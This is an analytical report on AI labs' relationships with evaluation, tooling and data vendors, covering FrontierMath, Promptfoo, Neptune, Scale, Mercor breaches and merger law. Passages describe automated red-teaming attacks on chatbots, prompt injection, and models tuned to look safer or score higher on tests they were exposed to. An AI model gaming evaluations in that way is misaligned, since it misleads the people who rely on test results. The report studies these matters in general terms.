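A lab can compromise a test's neutrality without owning any part of the tester. In November 2024, Epoch AI, an independent research group, introduced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, unpublished math problems. The best models then available solved fewer than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved more than 25%. Epoch had not disclosed until then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

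Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu replied to critics in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch had made a mistake in not being more open. Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a held-out set of 50 that Epoch was still completing. Epoch also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

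Even if OpenAI kept that promise, access was useful. A developer that has seen a test's problems can choose training topics to match them, or compare several versions of its model on the test and announce the best result. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, personally believed that OpenAI's score was legitimate, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had done its own evaluation.

In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. OpenAI had tested an earlier version on a somewhat different set of problems, probably with more computing power, so the lower score doesn't show that the company cheated. But readers who had seen only the December announcement would have expected the product to do much better.

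The held-out set was a sensible remedy, but with only 50 problems it was a weak one. If a model's true success rate is 25%, chance alone can move its score on a set that small by 12 percentage points in either direction. Epoch could have detected a model that had memorized most of the other solutions, but not one that had gained a few points from early access.

OpenAI's contract gave it more access to FrontierMath than Meta is known to have had to any of Scale's private tests. Meta's stake creates a different problem because it lasts longer than a contract for one benchmark and covers everything Scale publishes. OpenAI has since bought a testing company of its own, Promptfoo.

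### Who may audit a lab

Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that month (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The agreement carries out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. The reported terms do not define auditor independence. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so any rule on independence they include would come after the companies have chosen their auditors.

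Financial auditing has stricter rules. Under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's rules, an accounting firm is not independent of a client that has any direct investment in the firm. If the same rule applied to AI audits, Scale could not audit Meta. The Commission also considers whether an auditor has a "mutual or conflicting interest" with its client, which would count against Scale auditing OpenAI or Google while Meta owns 49% of Scale.

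Another of the Commission's tests is whether auditors would be checking their own work. Applied to AI, it would exclude any vendor that had supplied training data for the model under audit, whoever owned the vendor. Mercor and Surge would be barred from auditing many of their customers. The labs would have to hire auditors that do not sell them data, and those firms would still depend on the labs for fees and access to unreleased models.

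## OpenAI's purchases of Neptune and Promptfoo

OpenAI bought two companies that make software for AI developers, announcing the Neptune deal in December 2025 and the Promptfoo deal in March 2026. The purchases show how one lab has treated a supplier's outside customers after buying it. OpenAI shut Neptune's service to all of them within about three months. Promptfoo was still free to download in November 2026 and still tested competitors' models. Neither company supplies human labor, so the purchases can't show what a lab would do with a workforce of raters.

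### The Neptune shutdown

Neptune's software collected measurements of a model's progress during training, charted them and let researchers compare training runs. OpenAI had used the software for more than a year before the purchase, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025). When OpenAI (2025) announced the agreement on December 3, it said that the two companies had also developed tools together and that it planned to build Neptune's software into its own training systems.

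Neptune's other customers included Samsung, HP and Roche, according to Verdict. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires AI tooling provider Neptune to enhance its model training workflows* (2025) repeated a claim from Neptune's website that more than 60,000 AI researchers used the product. In its press kit, Neptune described its platform as "used by leading AI labs". The plural suggests that at least one of OpenAI's competitors was a customer, but Neptune did not name any.

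On the day of the announcement, Neptune's founder and chief executive told these customers that the company would wind down its external services (Niedźwiedź, 2025, *We are joining OpenAI*). Neptune stopped accepting new customers and adding features. Customers of the hosted service, which ran on Neptune's own servers, had until March 5, 2026 to move their records elsewhere, and Neptune (2025) promised to refund any unused time they had paid for. The service ended on March 6, a day later than planned, according to Neptune's *Service shutdown overview*. Neptune then permanently deleted all remaining customer data, including training settings, measurements, logs and uploaded files.

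Customers who ran the software on their own computers negotiated separate timetables. But Neptune told them to download the installation files before March 8, when it planned to delete those too.

Neptune promised not to transfer customer content or personal information to OpenAI. The customer content would interest a competitor because it shows which training settings a company tried and how well each one worked. Deleting it makes the promise easier to believe, since OpenAI can't read it later. But deletion doesn't remove what Neptune's staff remembered from helping customers, and Scale's firewall had the same gap.

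Every outside customer lost Neptune's service, including any that competed with OpenAI. For a competing lab, the effect was the same as input foreclosure. Weakening competitors probably wasn't the purpose, though, because OpenAI had nothing to gain from cutting off a drug company such as Roche. It evidently wanted Neptune's 60 employees to work only for OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law, The Information reported a price of less than $400 million, or at most about $6.7 million per employee. Neptune had raised a little over $18 million from investors, so the sales OpenAI gave up were probably small compared with the price.

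The refusal test described earlier counts only what an owner gains from weaker rivals. In Neptune's case, the owner may also gain the supplier's undivided attention, which can make turning customers away worthwhile even if no rival suffers. For human feedback vendors, this reason would be strongest where expertise is scarce. A lab that could use every available specialist in some field might buy the company that employs them and have them all work only for it.

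### Why the harm was limited

Neptune's customers could replace the tracker fairly easily. It only recorded what happened during training, so a customer could switch to another tracker without changing its model. Neptune supplied a tool for exporting old records and published guides for moving them to products such as Comet, Lightning AI and ZenML. ZenML is open source, so a customer can run it on its own computers and keep using it even if someone buys the company behind it.

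Customers still had to rewrite the code that sent measurements to Neptune and copy years of records within 92 days, perhaps during long training runs. Neptune published the last of its guides, for a tracker called GoodSeed, on February 17, with 16 days left. It also left read-only copies of some of its code on GitHub, but the programs that customers used to send data to Neptune were of little use without Neptune's servers.

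### What Promptfoo's users were promised

Promptfoo tests applications built on language models, such as a shop's customer-service chatbot. A developer describes the application in a short file. Promptfoo then generates attacks and sends them to the application, for example messages meant to make the chatbot reveal another customer's order. A language model grades the replies. When an attack succeeds, the software analyzes why it worked and tries variations to find deeper faults. Developers also use Promptfoo for ordinary quality tests and to compare several companies' models side by side.

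On March 9, 2026, Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, announced in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that they had agreed to sell the company, which had 23 employees. They wrote that more than 350,000 developers had used the software, that 130,000 used it each month, and that its users included teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500, or more than 125 companies. Most of those companies probably used the free version. In July 2025, Promptfoo had said that just over 30 Fortune 500 companies were running its enterprise platform, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*.

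The founders promised to keep Promptfoo open source, to go on serving its current customers and to support "a diverse range of providers and models". OpenAI (2026) also promised to continue the open-source project while building the technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents. In a post on X, it pledged to keep the current license. In its announcement, OpenAI did not repeat the founders' promise to support other developers' models. Neither company announced a firewall like the one Scale promised its customers. Promptfoo (2026) told users on March 16 that it had joined OpenAI, so the sale apparently closed within a week.

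### What has happened since

OpenAI has kept the public promises so far. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) reports that Promptfoo still had its original MIT license on November 9, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code. Its developers had published a new version on October 25 and changed the code on November 9.

Promptfoo also still supports competitors' models. Releases since the purchase added support for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to AppSec Santa. The site counted 394 code contributors, compared with about 248 at the time of the sale. The count is cumulative, so it cannot fall, but outsiders evidently kept contributing after the sale.

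In June 2026, OpenAI began closing Evals, its own testing service, and recommended that users move to Promptfoo, where they would have to rebuild their tests by hand (OpenAI, 2026). Existing tests became read-only on October 31, and OpenAI scheduled the shutdown for November 30, according to its *Deprecations*. Evals users had about 180 days to leave, nearly twice as long as Neptune's users had. The decision gives OpenAI more reason to maintain Promptfoo, since neglecting it would now let down customers OpenAI had sent there.

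No public report describes a customer leaving Promptfoo because of the purchase. Sacra predicts that companies using several labs' models may prefer a tester without a conflict of interest, but it names none that have switched. The lack of reports is weak evidence that customers stayed, because a team can stop using a free program without telling anyone. Google's plan to leave Scale, by contrast, became news because so much money was at stake.

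At the time of the sale, Promptfoo's website listed teams at two rival labs, Anthropic and Google, among its users. In April 2026, its GitHub page still advertised that OpenAI and Anthropic used the software. These are Promptfoo's own claims, and a single team at each company would be enough to make them true. They don't show how much either competitor relied on the tool or whether they still do.

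### What an open license protects

OpenAI could put a different license on future versions of Promptfoo, but the existing open license means it can't take back the copies people already have. If OpenAI stopped development or dropped support for Claude, others could continue from the last open version by creating their own version, called a fork.

This also weakens any incentive to cut off rivals, because a lab that kept its copy of Promptfoo would lose very little at first. But a fork would fall behind over time, because testing new models requires new attacks and the people who know the code best work for OpenAI.

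| What a user relies on | Does the license secure it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The current code | Yes | The user |
| Future attacks and features | No | OpenAI, unless others maintain a fork |
| Attacks that run only on Promptfoo's servers | No | OpenAI |
| Secrecy of results sent to those servers | No | OpenAI, within its contracts and privacy terms |
| Fair grading | Partly, because users can read the code and choose another grader | The user, for tests that can run locally |

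The tool is open source, but some of its tests run only on the company's servers, including those for harmful content, bias, and medical and financial advice, according to Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy*. Several of the more elaborate attack methods also need these servers. Free users are limited to 10,000 probes (single attack messages) a month, and according to Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference*, this limit applies even to people who use their own models to write and grade the attacks. Developers of a fork could remove the limit for tests that run locally, but they would have to build replacements for everything that depends on the servers.

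Private results are harder to protect. A user who starts a red-team test without supplying an OpenAI account or another model sends the attack, the application's reply and the grading criteria to Promptfoo's servers, which OpenAI now owns. A user who supplies an OpenAI account sends the same material directly to OpenAI. Either way, a company testing a product built on Claude could be giving Claude's competitor a list of attacks that work on the product.

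Users can avoid this. Promptfoo's instructions show how to make a Claude model the grader, and its paid on-premises version sends nothing to outside servers. A rival lab testing an unreleased model would presumably take one of these steps, but an ordinary business might never change the default settings.

OpenAI does not use business customers' data to improve its models unless they agree. That policy covers tests run through a customer's own OpenAI account, but a promise not to train on data does not prevent OpenAI's staff from seeing it. Four days after announcing the sale, Promptfoo revised its privacy notice for individual users. The revised notice allows it to share personal information with other companies in its corporate group (Promptfoo, 2026). Business customers have separate contracts, whose terms are not public.

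Ownership could also affect how models compare on Promptfoo's tests. OpenAI could train its models to resist Promptfoo's attacks before releasing them, and the models would then look safer on those tests than on attacks they weren't trained against. This wouldn't require falsifying a grade or choosing favorable tasks, the risks already described for Scale's rankings. Webster and D'Angelo wrote that they would integrate their technology "within the model and infrastructure layers", which would be good for security but might also have this effect. Competitors can train against the attacks in the open-source code too, but they don't have the same access to the attacks on Promptfoo's servers.

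OpenAI can also keep its best new tools to itself. In July 2026 it revealed GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it built to find weaknesses in its own models and decided not to release (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*). OpenAI used it to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in text that a model reads. Nothing published links GPT-Red to Promptfoo, and there is a good reason not to publish a program so good at attacking AI systems. But Promptfoo's license gives outsiders no claim on GPT-Red. OpenAI has also begun selling businesses a managed service, listed next to the free software in its *Red teaming*, and could reserve new features for those customers.

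Open licensing would protect a human feedback vendor's customers even less, because no license can give them the right to a person's time. Rivals could still use any rating software, rubrics or RL environment code that the vendor had published before a lab bought it.

### Why the two outcomes differed

OpenAI bought Neptune so that its own researchers could use the tools, and they gained nothing from Roche's use of them. It bought Promptfoo to serve businesses that run AI agents, which were already Promptfoo's customers. Many of these businesses use models from several developers, so a version of Promptfoo that tested only OpenAI's models would have been less useful to them.

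Promptfoo's license probably mattered less than this to OpenAI's decision, but it would limit the harm to users if OpenAI later changed its mind. They could keep using the version they have for as long as they needed to find another tool, whereas Neptune's customers had to leave by a date that Neptune set.

If a lab bought a human feedback vendor for its scarce experts, it would have the same reason to withdraw them from other customers as OpenAI had with Neptune. But it would have a reason to keep serving those customers if it wanted the vendor's sales to them, as Meta reportedly argued it did with Scale.

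### Haize Labs and buyers that are not labs

In September 2026, the Toronto holding company Beacon bought Haize Labs, which had done red-teaming for frontier labs. Beacon did not disclose the price. Its software firms serve more than 22,000 businesses and institutions, "from campgrounds to construction companies", as Dina reported. Unlike OpenAI, Beacon does not compete with the frontier labs, so it gains nothing if one of them falls behind and has little use for their secrets. It also has no model of its own to favor if Haize ever publishes a comparison of models.

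The labs may still lose Haize's help. Its team has become Beacon's applied AI research group, and its chief executive, Leonard Tang, will lead work on an AI system for Beacon's companies. If this work takes up the whole team, the labs will have one fewer outside tester, just as they would if a competitor had bought Haize and kept it for itself.

Other buyers have more reason to keep selling to outsiders. Zscaler agreed to buy SPLX in November 2025, and CrowdStrike agreed to buy Dreadnode a year later. Both buyers sell cybersecurity to other businesses, so red-teaming is one more product to offer them. Agent Security Index lists six commercial red-teaming platforms besides Promptfoo, none owned by a frontier lab. Three of the best-known free alternatives belong to NVIDIA, Microsoft and Tencent, which also develop AI models. Users who want a free tool without that conflict of interest can choose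 Inspect, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, or AgentDojo, from the university ETH Zurich.

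## Leaks at vendors, with and without a lab as owner

Vendors can leak customers' secrets whether or not a lab owns them. In the year after Meta bought its stake in Scale AI, reporters found Scale's project files open to anyone with a link, Scale accused Mercor of taking its confidential documents, and hackers broke into Mercor. Meta's stake in Scale played no direct part in any of these.

Information can get out of a vendor in four ways, and ownership affects them to different degrees.

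| Route | Known case | Does it matter whether a lab owns the vendor? |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate sharing with the owner | None public | Yes, because an independent vendor has no owner that competes with its customers |
| Staff changing employers | Alexandr Wang's move to Meta; Scale's allegations against Mercor | Partly, because the owner can easily hire the vendor's staff, but so can others |
| Careless storage | Scale's open Google Docs | Very little |
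| Outside attack | The Mercor breach | Very little, though a lab might pay for better security |

### Whether Meta received rivals' data

No public evidence shows Meta receiving a competitor's data through Scale. Neither Google nor OpenAI has publicly accused Scale of passing anything on.

This is only mildly reassuring, because a customer would struggle to detect such sharing. If Meta began training its models on tasks like Google's, Google couldn't tell whether Meta had seen Google's instructions, hired similar experts or come up with the same idea independently. Records of who opened which files at Scale would be much better evidence, but they are not public.

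Scale had good reasons to keep its promises. If a leak to Meta had been proven, Scale would have lost its remaining lab customers and probably faced lawsuits. The departing labs also soon stopped giving Scale anything new, which limited what Meta could have gained from a leak.

### Files open to anyone with the link

In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale kept client work in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Its reporters viewed thousands of pages in 85 documents, which covered projects for Google, xAI and Meta.

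Google's files were probably the most revealing. At least seven manuals marked confidential explained what Google thought was wrong with Bard, its chatbot's name until early 2024, and how Scale's workers should fix it. The files also showed that Google had used ChatGPT to improve Bard. xAI's files included 700 prompts for Xylophone, a project to make a chatbot better at conversation. Meta's confidential training documents were also open, with links to example recordings.

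Other files listed workers' names and private email addresses, and some named people whom Scale suspected of cheating. Outsiders could edit some of the documents. Scale said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing documents publicly from its systems. Business Insider reported no sign that hackers had used the files.

By then the Bard manuals were too old to be of much use to a competitor. But they would have been valuable when they were new, before Meta owned 49% of Scale. Scale probably left the documents exposed because an open link is the easiest way to give instructions to thousands of freelancers who come and go. Any vendor with a similar workforce would be tempted to do the same.

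The report appeared days after Scale publicly promised to isolate each customer's data. It probably didn't cause Google and OpenAI to leave, since news of their departures came earlier, but it can't have helped Scale win either company back.

### What people take to their next job

Scale sued Mercor and a former Scale manager, Eugene Ling, in federal court in San Francisco on September 3, 2025. According to Claims Journal (2025), Scale alleges that Ling downloaded more than 100 confidential documents to a personal Google Drive while in contact with Mercor, met Mercor's Brendan Foody while still working for Scale, and approached one of Scale's large customers on Mercor's behalf before leaving. Many of the documents concerned this customer, which Scale did not name. In its complaint, Scale called them "a roadmap for unfairly competing with Scale", according to Law360's *Scale AI, Inc. v. Mercor.io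 Corporation et al* (2025).

Mercor's co-founder Surya Midha replied that Ling had told the company about old documents in a personal drive, and that Mercor had never opened them. He said Mercor had offered six days earlier to have Ling destroy the files. According to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025), Scale's spokesperson answered that this would destroy key evidence. Ling also responded on X the day Scale sued, which Briefly's *Bay Area AI companies embroiled in trade secrets fight* calls an unusual move.

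Both companies say that Ling kept Scale documents in a personal drive, but they disagree about whether Mercor used them. Scale also says that Mercor's lawyer conceded that Ling was working on the same customer's account. That would have given Ling a reason to use the files, but it doesn't prove Ling did. There appears to be no public report of a ruling, settlement or dismissal, so the allegations remain unproven.

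As described, the documents were mostly about how Scale planned to serve and sell to its customer. They are probably less sensitive than a rating guideline, though a sales plan for an AI lab could easily include what the lab intends to buy next.

It is harder to stop people from using what they remember. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the same federal court dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI for the second time and did not let xAI amend it again. xAI had accused OpenAI of poaching its employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information. Lin found that asking new hires about their past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

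The ruling depended on what xAI had alleged, and it doesn't allow former employees to reveal secrets. But it suggests that a lab would have trouble suing Meta merely for hiring Wang and asking him about his job at Scale. Lawyers say in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* that companies keep filing such suits partly because the law gives AI technology little other protection.

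Meta's deal took Wang and about ten colleagues directly to a competitor of Scale's customers. It also gave the staff who stayed good reasons to look for work elsewhere, because customers left and layoffs followed a month later. Midha said that Mercor had hired "many people who departed Scale". A lab's purchase of a vendor can therefore spread what the staff know to companies other than the buyer.

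Experts may also bring other companies' secrets into a lab's training data. David Bevvino-Berv, a Mercor contractor who used to work at Goldman Sachs, is suing Mercor and alleges having seen financial models and prompts that other workers seemed to have taken from companies. Law in Action quotes this claim from The Wall Street Journal. If the claim is true, a lab could be training on stolen material without knowing.

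### The break-in at Mercor

Hackers reached Mercor in March 2026 through LiteLLM, a free program that connects applications to AI models from many companies. The Record reports that they apparently took over an account a LiteLLM developer used to publish new versions, and released versions containing malicious code. The code collected passwords and access keys from infected computers and sent them to the attackers, according to TechInformed. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) shows how widely the attack spread.

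Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Lapsus$, a gang that steals data to extort money, claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes from the company. The claimed haul included 939 gigabytes of source code, according to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). Samples that the gang published appeared to contain Slack messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the gang's claims, so the four-terabyte total comes only from the gang. The Record's account of the claim mentions hundreds of gigabytes.

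It is unclear whether the thieves got the labs' secrets. Nolan says the reports that they took customers' datasets and details of secret projects are unconfirmed. But TechInformed points out that, according to Mercor's help pages, projects can use Slack, Airtable and Notion. If the gang really has Mercor's Slack messages, some of those messages are probably about work for labs.

The claims about the contractors' data are more detailed. *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) reports that Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits by April 22. The plaintiffs say the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Mercor strongly disputes what it calls the suits' "speculative claims".

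The screenshots matter to labs as well as to workers. Bevvino-Berv alleges that monitoring software Mercor required captured the use of around 240 applications, including a bank account. Software that records a contractor's screen during a job for a lab also records the lab's prompts and its model's answers, which creates another copy of material the lab wants to keep secret.

A Meta spokesperson told Bindley that the company had paused its work with Mercor and was investigating. Anthropic declined to comment and OpenAI did not respond, so Meta is the only lab known from these accounts to have paused work. A July article by Dina (2026), *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, says in its headline that the breach "cost it Meta" and lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers. There is no public report that Meta has returned.

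### Why a breach cost Mercor less than a shareholder cost Scale

Google reportedly left Scale because information might leak, but most of Mercor's big customers seem to have stayed even after thieves broke into its systems. Mercor's annualized revenue roughly quadrupled between the end of 2025 and October 2026, so there can't have been a lasting exodus of customers, though some labs may have cut back quietly for a few weeks.

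One reason may be that leaving Mercor would barely have reduced the danger, since an attack on widely used software could have hit the next vendor just as easily, while leaving Scale removed a risk that the independent vendors did not have.

A lab that owns a vendor and gets a rival's training plans has experts who understand them, and can use them at once. A criminal gang mostly wants money and may not know which of its many stolen files a competitor would pay for. This somewhat reduces the risk to the lab whose data was stolen, though less so if the gang publishes everything.

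Mercor's size probably mattered too, since the labs would have had trouble moving so much work quickly. Meta could stop using Mercor more easily than most because it had Scale and its own engineers to fall back on.

### One breach, several labs

When Google and OpenAI moved work away from Scale, they reduced the danger from Meta but put more of their material with the same few vendors. Suppose that every vendor has a 5% chance of a serious breach each year (an invented figure), that a breach exposes all of a vendor's customers, and that breaches at different vendors are unrelated. The table compares four labs that each use a different vendor with four labs that share one.

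| In one year | Four separate vendors | One shared vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one lab is exposed | 18.5% | 5% |
| Chance that all four are exposed | About 1 in 160,000 | 5% |
| Average number of labs exposed | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When labs share a vendor, breaches are rarer but each one affects more labs, and on average each lab is as likely to suffer one as before. A large vendor can afford better security than a small one, which would lower the 5% chance of a breach, but it is also a more tempting target.

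A leak's effect on competition depends on who gets the data. If all four labs' guidelines became public at once, none would gain much on the other three, because each would have lost its own secrets too. A company outside the group would gain the most, since it could study several leading labs' methods without revealing its own.

The left-hand column is too optimistic, because vendors use much of the same software. The LiteLLM attack could have reached four vendors on the same day. Vendors can also be exposed through their own suppliers. Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company, suffered two breaches in October 2026, and in the second the hackers got in through a cloud provider that hosted its research machines. They took datasets and billing information (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Notion, which Mercor's projects can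 use, then announced that the breaches had affected some Notion customers. A lab that checks only the vendor it pays would miss these risks.

### How labs can protect themselves

A lab can split its work among several vendors so that no single breach exposes everything, but this works only if each vendor gets a different part. If each of five vendors has a 5% risk of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is about 23%. A guideline for the model's behavior that all five hold is therefore more than four times as likely to leak as one held by a single vendor. The lab would do better to give one vendor the coding work and another the medical work, and to keep the general guideline as short as it can.

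Labs also hide their names from raters, as the lab that Katya worked for did, but contractors told Business Insider that they could often work out which client a code-named Scale project was for, sometimes by asking the chatbot. Anyone who stole the vendor's contracts would also learn the name. Hiding it still makes a stray document less useful to someone who finds it without context.

Limits on access give more protection. If each rater can open only the current task, and loses access when the project ends, a dishonest or careless rater can leak only a small part of the project. This would have prevented most of the exposure in Scale's Google Docs. It is less effective against an attacker with stolen passwords or keys, whom the system may treat as an authorized user. Deleting data when a project ends, as most of Scale's contracts reportedly required, protects against that attacker too. But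 the vendor has to delete the screenshots, chat messages and backups as well as the main files.

For its most sensitive work, a lab can have raters log in to the lab's own systems, so that the vendor never stores the prompts or answers. A rater can still photograph the screen, and the vendor's monitoring software may still record it. The lab also has to let a large, changing group of outsiders into its systems. In its account of the Mercor hack, the security firm Halborn (2026) writes that unauthorized users gained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had considered too dangerous to release. Halborn seems to imply that they used details from the Mercor leak, which would mean that a breach at a vendor helped outsiders reach a lab's model. Halborn is a secondary source, and the link needs confirmation from Anthropic or Mercor.

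A lab's own systems are not necessarily safer than a vendor's. *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that hackers used stolen credentials to take Meta's source code and the personal data of about 1,500 people, most of them employees. *Meta's Program That Spies on Every Employee's Computer Just Blew Up* (Landymore, 2026) describes an internal leak at Meta in June 2026 from a program that gathered training data from its employees' computers. Bringing the work in-house removes the risk that a vendor's owner will read it, but leaves the risks of careless handling and attack.

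Audits are best at finding lasting faults. An auditor who searched for documents with open links could have found Scale's in an afternoon. The malicious LiteLLM code was gone within hours of its discovery, so a yearly inspection would almost certainly have missed it. *Mercor hit with 5 contractor lawsuits in a week over data breach* reports that some contractors have named a security audit firm and the company that maintains LiteLLM in their complaints. If courts hold such firms liable, auditors may become more careful about what they certify.

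Contracts can require all of these measures and make the vendor pay if it doesn't follow them. But a lab has to discover a leak and prove where it came from before it can collect damages, and damages don't remove what a competitor has already learned. Contracts are most useful against careless storage, which the lab can check for itself, and least useful against former employees who remember confidential information or an owner who secretly reads a file. A lab's ownership of the vendor affects these last two kinds of leak most.

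## What merger law asks and how Meta's stake fits

Merger law is meant to protect competition as a whole, whereas a contract protects only the customer that signed it. The US government can use merger law to stop a lab from buying into a vendor or to undo the purchase years later. The law does not exempt minority stakes or non-voting shares, so the government could have challenged Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI from the start. No authority has announced a review of the purchase, and there is little public evidence of harm to competition.

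### The Clayton Act test

Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 bars a company from acquiring "the whole or any part" of another company's stock if the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", according to Justia's *Acquisition by one corporation of stock of another* (2024). Because of the word "may", the government has to show that harm is reasonably likely, not that it has already happened. It also has to identify the market in which competition would be harmed. For Meta and Scale, this would most naturally be the market for frontier AI models, where Meta's rivals need human feedback as a product.

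Section 7 doesn't apply to people who buy stock "solely for investment" and don't use it to reduce competition. Meta could hardly rely on this exemption. It hired Scale's chief executive as part of the deal, and its spokesperson told Axios that the two companies would "deepen the work we do together".

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department enforce the act. Their 2023 Merger Guidelines explain how they assess deals. The guidelines are not legally binding, but judges often consult them.

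Guideline 5 covers mergers that could limit rivals' access to a product they use to compete. Like economists, the agencies ask whether the merged company would have the ability and incentive to limit that access. The guidelines set no formal market-share test for such deals, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines With Significant Changes*. But the agencies say in a footnote that they will infer that a company has or is approaching monopoly power if its share is 50% or more. They may also object at a lower share if the product is important to the companies that buy it.

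Scale's market share was probably below 50%. Even if Scale and Surge had been the only two vendors, their 2024 revenues would have given Scale a share of 42% to 45%. The government could define a narrower market, such as expert-written data. But OpenAI said it was leaving because Scale had too little expertise, which suggests that Scale was not dominant there either.

Guideline 5 also covers rivals' confidential information and describes two ways a deal can do harm. The merged company might use what it learns to anticipate or copy a rival's plans. Or rivals might stop dealing with it to avoid that risk (customer exit), and then compete less well because their remaining suppliers are worse or more expensive. An agency could therefore object to Meta's deal even if Scale never turned away a customer or leaked confidential information.

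Guideline 11 covers minority stakes and lists the rights that can make them harmful, such as appointing directors, influencing decisions and seeing sensitive information. Twelve advocacy groups quoted it at length in August 2025 when they asked the FTC to investigate Meta (Public Knowledge, *Investigate Meta’s de facto vertical acquisition of Scale AI*, 2025).

The guidelines date from the Biden administration. Both agencies confirmed on February 18, 2025 that they would keep them, according to WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025), although many lawyers had expected the Trump administration to withdraw them. The FTC quoted its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying that "constant turnover undermines agency credibility". In January 2026 an FTC lawyer said the guidelines were helping the agency assess AI mergers, according to Brown's *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (2026).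 There has been no sign of a replacement since then, so the guidelines are probably still in force in December 2026.

### Why Meta could close without asking first

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department of most large deals and wait, usually 30 days, before completing them. The notification threshold in 2026 is $133.9 million, according to Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026). Meta paid more than 100 times that for its stake. But when the target is a corporation, the act covers purchases of voting shares, not non-voting ones, as vLex's *Not Just Mergers FTC Highlights Commonly Missed HSR Reportable Transactions* explains. Meta and Scale finalized their deal four days after the first press reports.

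The advocacy groups were mistaken when they told the FTC that Meta's stake fell "just below the 50% threshold for mandatory reporting". At the price Meta paid, $133.9 million would have bought less than half of one percent of Scale, so even a tiny stake could have required a filing if it had carried votes. Without votes, even a 60% stake would not have required one.

Some non-voting shares can later become voting shares, which could complicate this. Under the rule in CustomsMobile's *Acquisitions of convertible voting securities*, buying such shares requires no notice, but converting them may. Berkshire Hathaway paid an $896,000 penalty in 2014 for not filing when it exchanged notes for voting shares. There is no public information on whether Meta's shares can convert.

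Newcomer reported, citing a single source, that Meta would transfer its voting rights to Alexandr Wang. If Meta bought voting shares and merely let Wang vote them, it may have needed to make an HSR filing. Meta describes the stake as non-voting, which makes this less likely. The agencies keep HSR filings confidential, so outsiders can't check whether Meta filed anyway.

Hiring Wang required no notice either. The act covers purchases of voting shares, assets and controlling interests in unincorporated businesses, according to Mondaq's summary, so it does not apply to hiring an employee. Technology companies have used this gap for "acquihires", in which they hire a startup's team and license its technology without buying the company.

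The Star's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) lists Meta's deal among these deals, but it differs from most of the others. Meta bought stock, so the government wouldn't have to argue that a team of employees counts as an asset under section 7. Scale also still had most of its staff after the layoffs of July 2025, so it would be hard to argue that the deal left it an empty shell.

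Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026) reports that, according to FTC commissioner Mark Meador, the agency can examine such deals even without a filing. But the buyer gains time when it doesn't have to file. By the time the agencies could have asked Scale for documents, Wang had left for Meta and Google was already looking for other vendors.

### Wang's two jobs

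Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies. Wang is Meta's chief AI officer and sits on Scale's board, but Meta is mainly Scale's customer. Meta's employees label data, though the company doesn't sell labeling to others. The two companies might compete a little in AI applications for businesses.

According to the statute's text on GovInfo, the ban does not apply if either company's competing sales are less than 2% of its total sales. Meta's revenue was about $164.5 billion in 2024, so for the ban to apply, it would have needed roughly $3.3 billion in sales that competed with Scale's. That is more than three times Scale's entire revenue, so the ban almost certainly doesn't cover Wang. It would also apply only if Meta's board had chosen Wang for the job, because the section defines an officer as someone the board chose.

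Section 8 applies to competitors, so it doesn't cover a supplier's director who works for one of its customers, even though such a director can learn a lot about the others. The government would have to raise Wang's board seat under section 7, as evidence that Meta's stake gives it influence or information.

### A 23% stake that broke the law

The closest Supreme Court precedent for a challenge is *United States v. du Pont* (1957). The chemical company du Pont bought about 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919, but the government did not sue until 1949. By then du Pont supplied roughly two-thirds of General Motors' paint and other finishes, and General Motors made nearly half of the country's cars.

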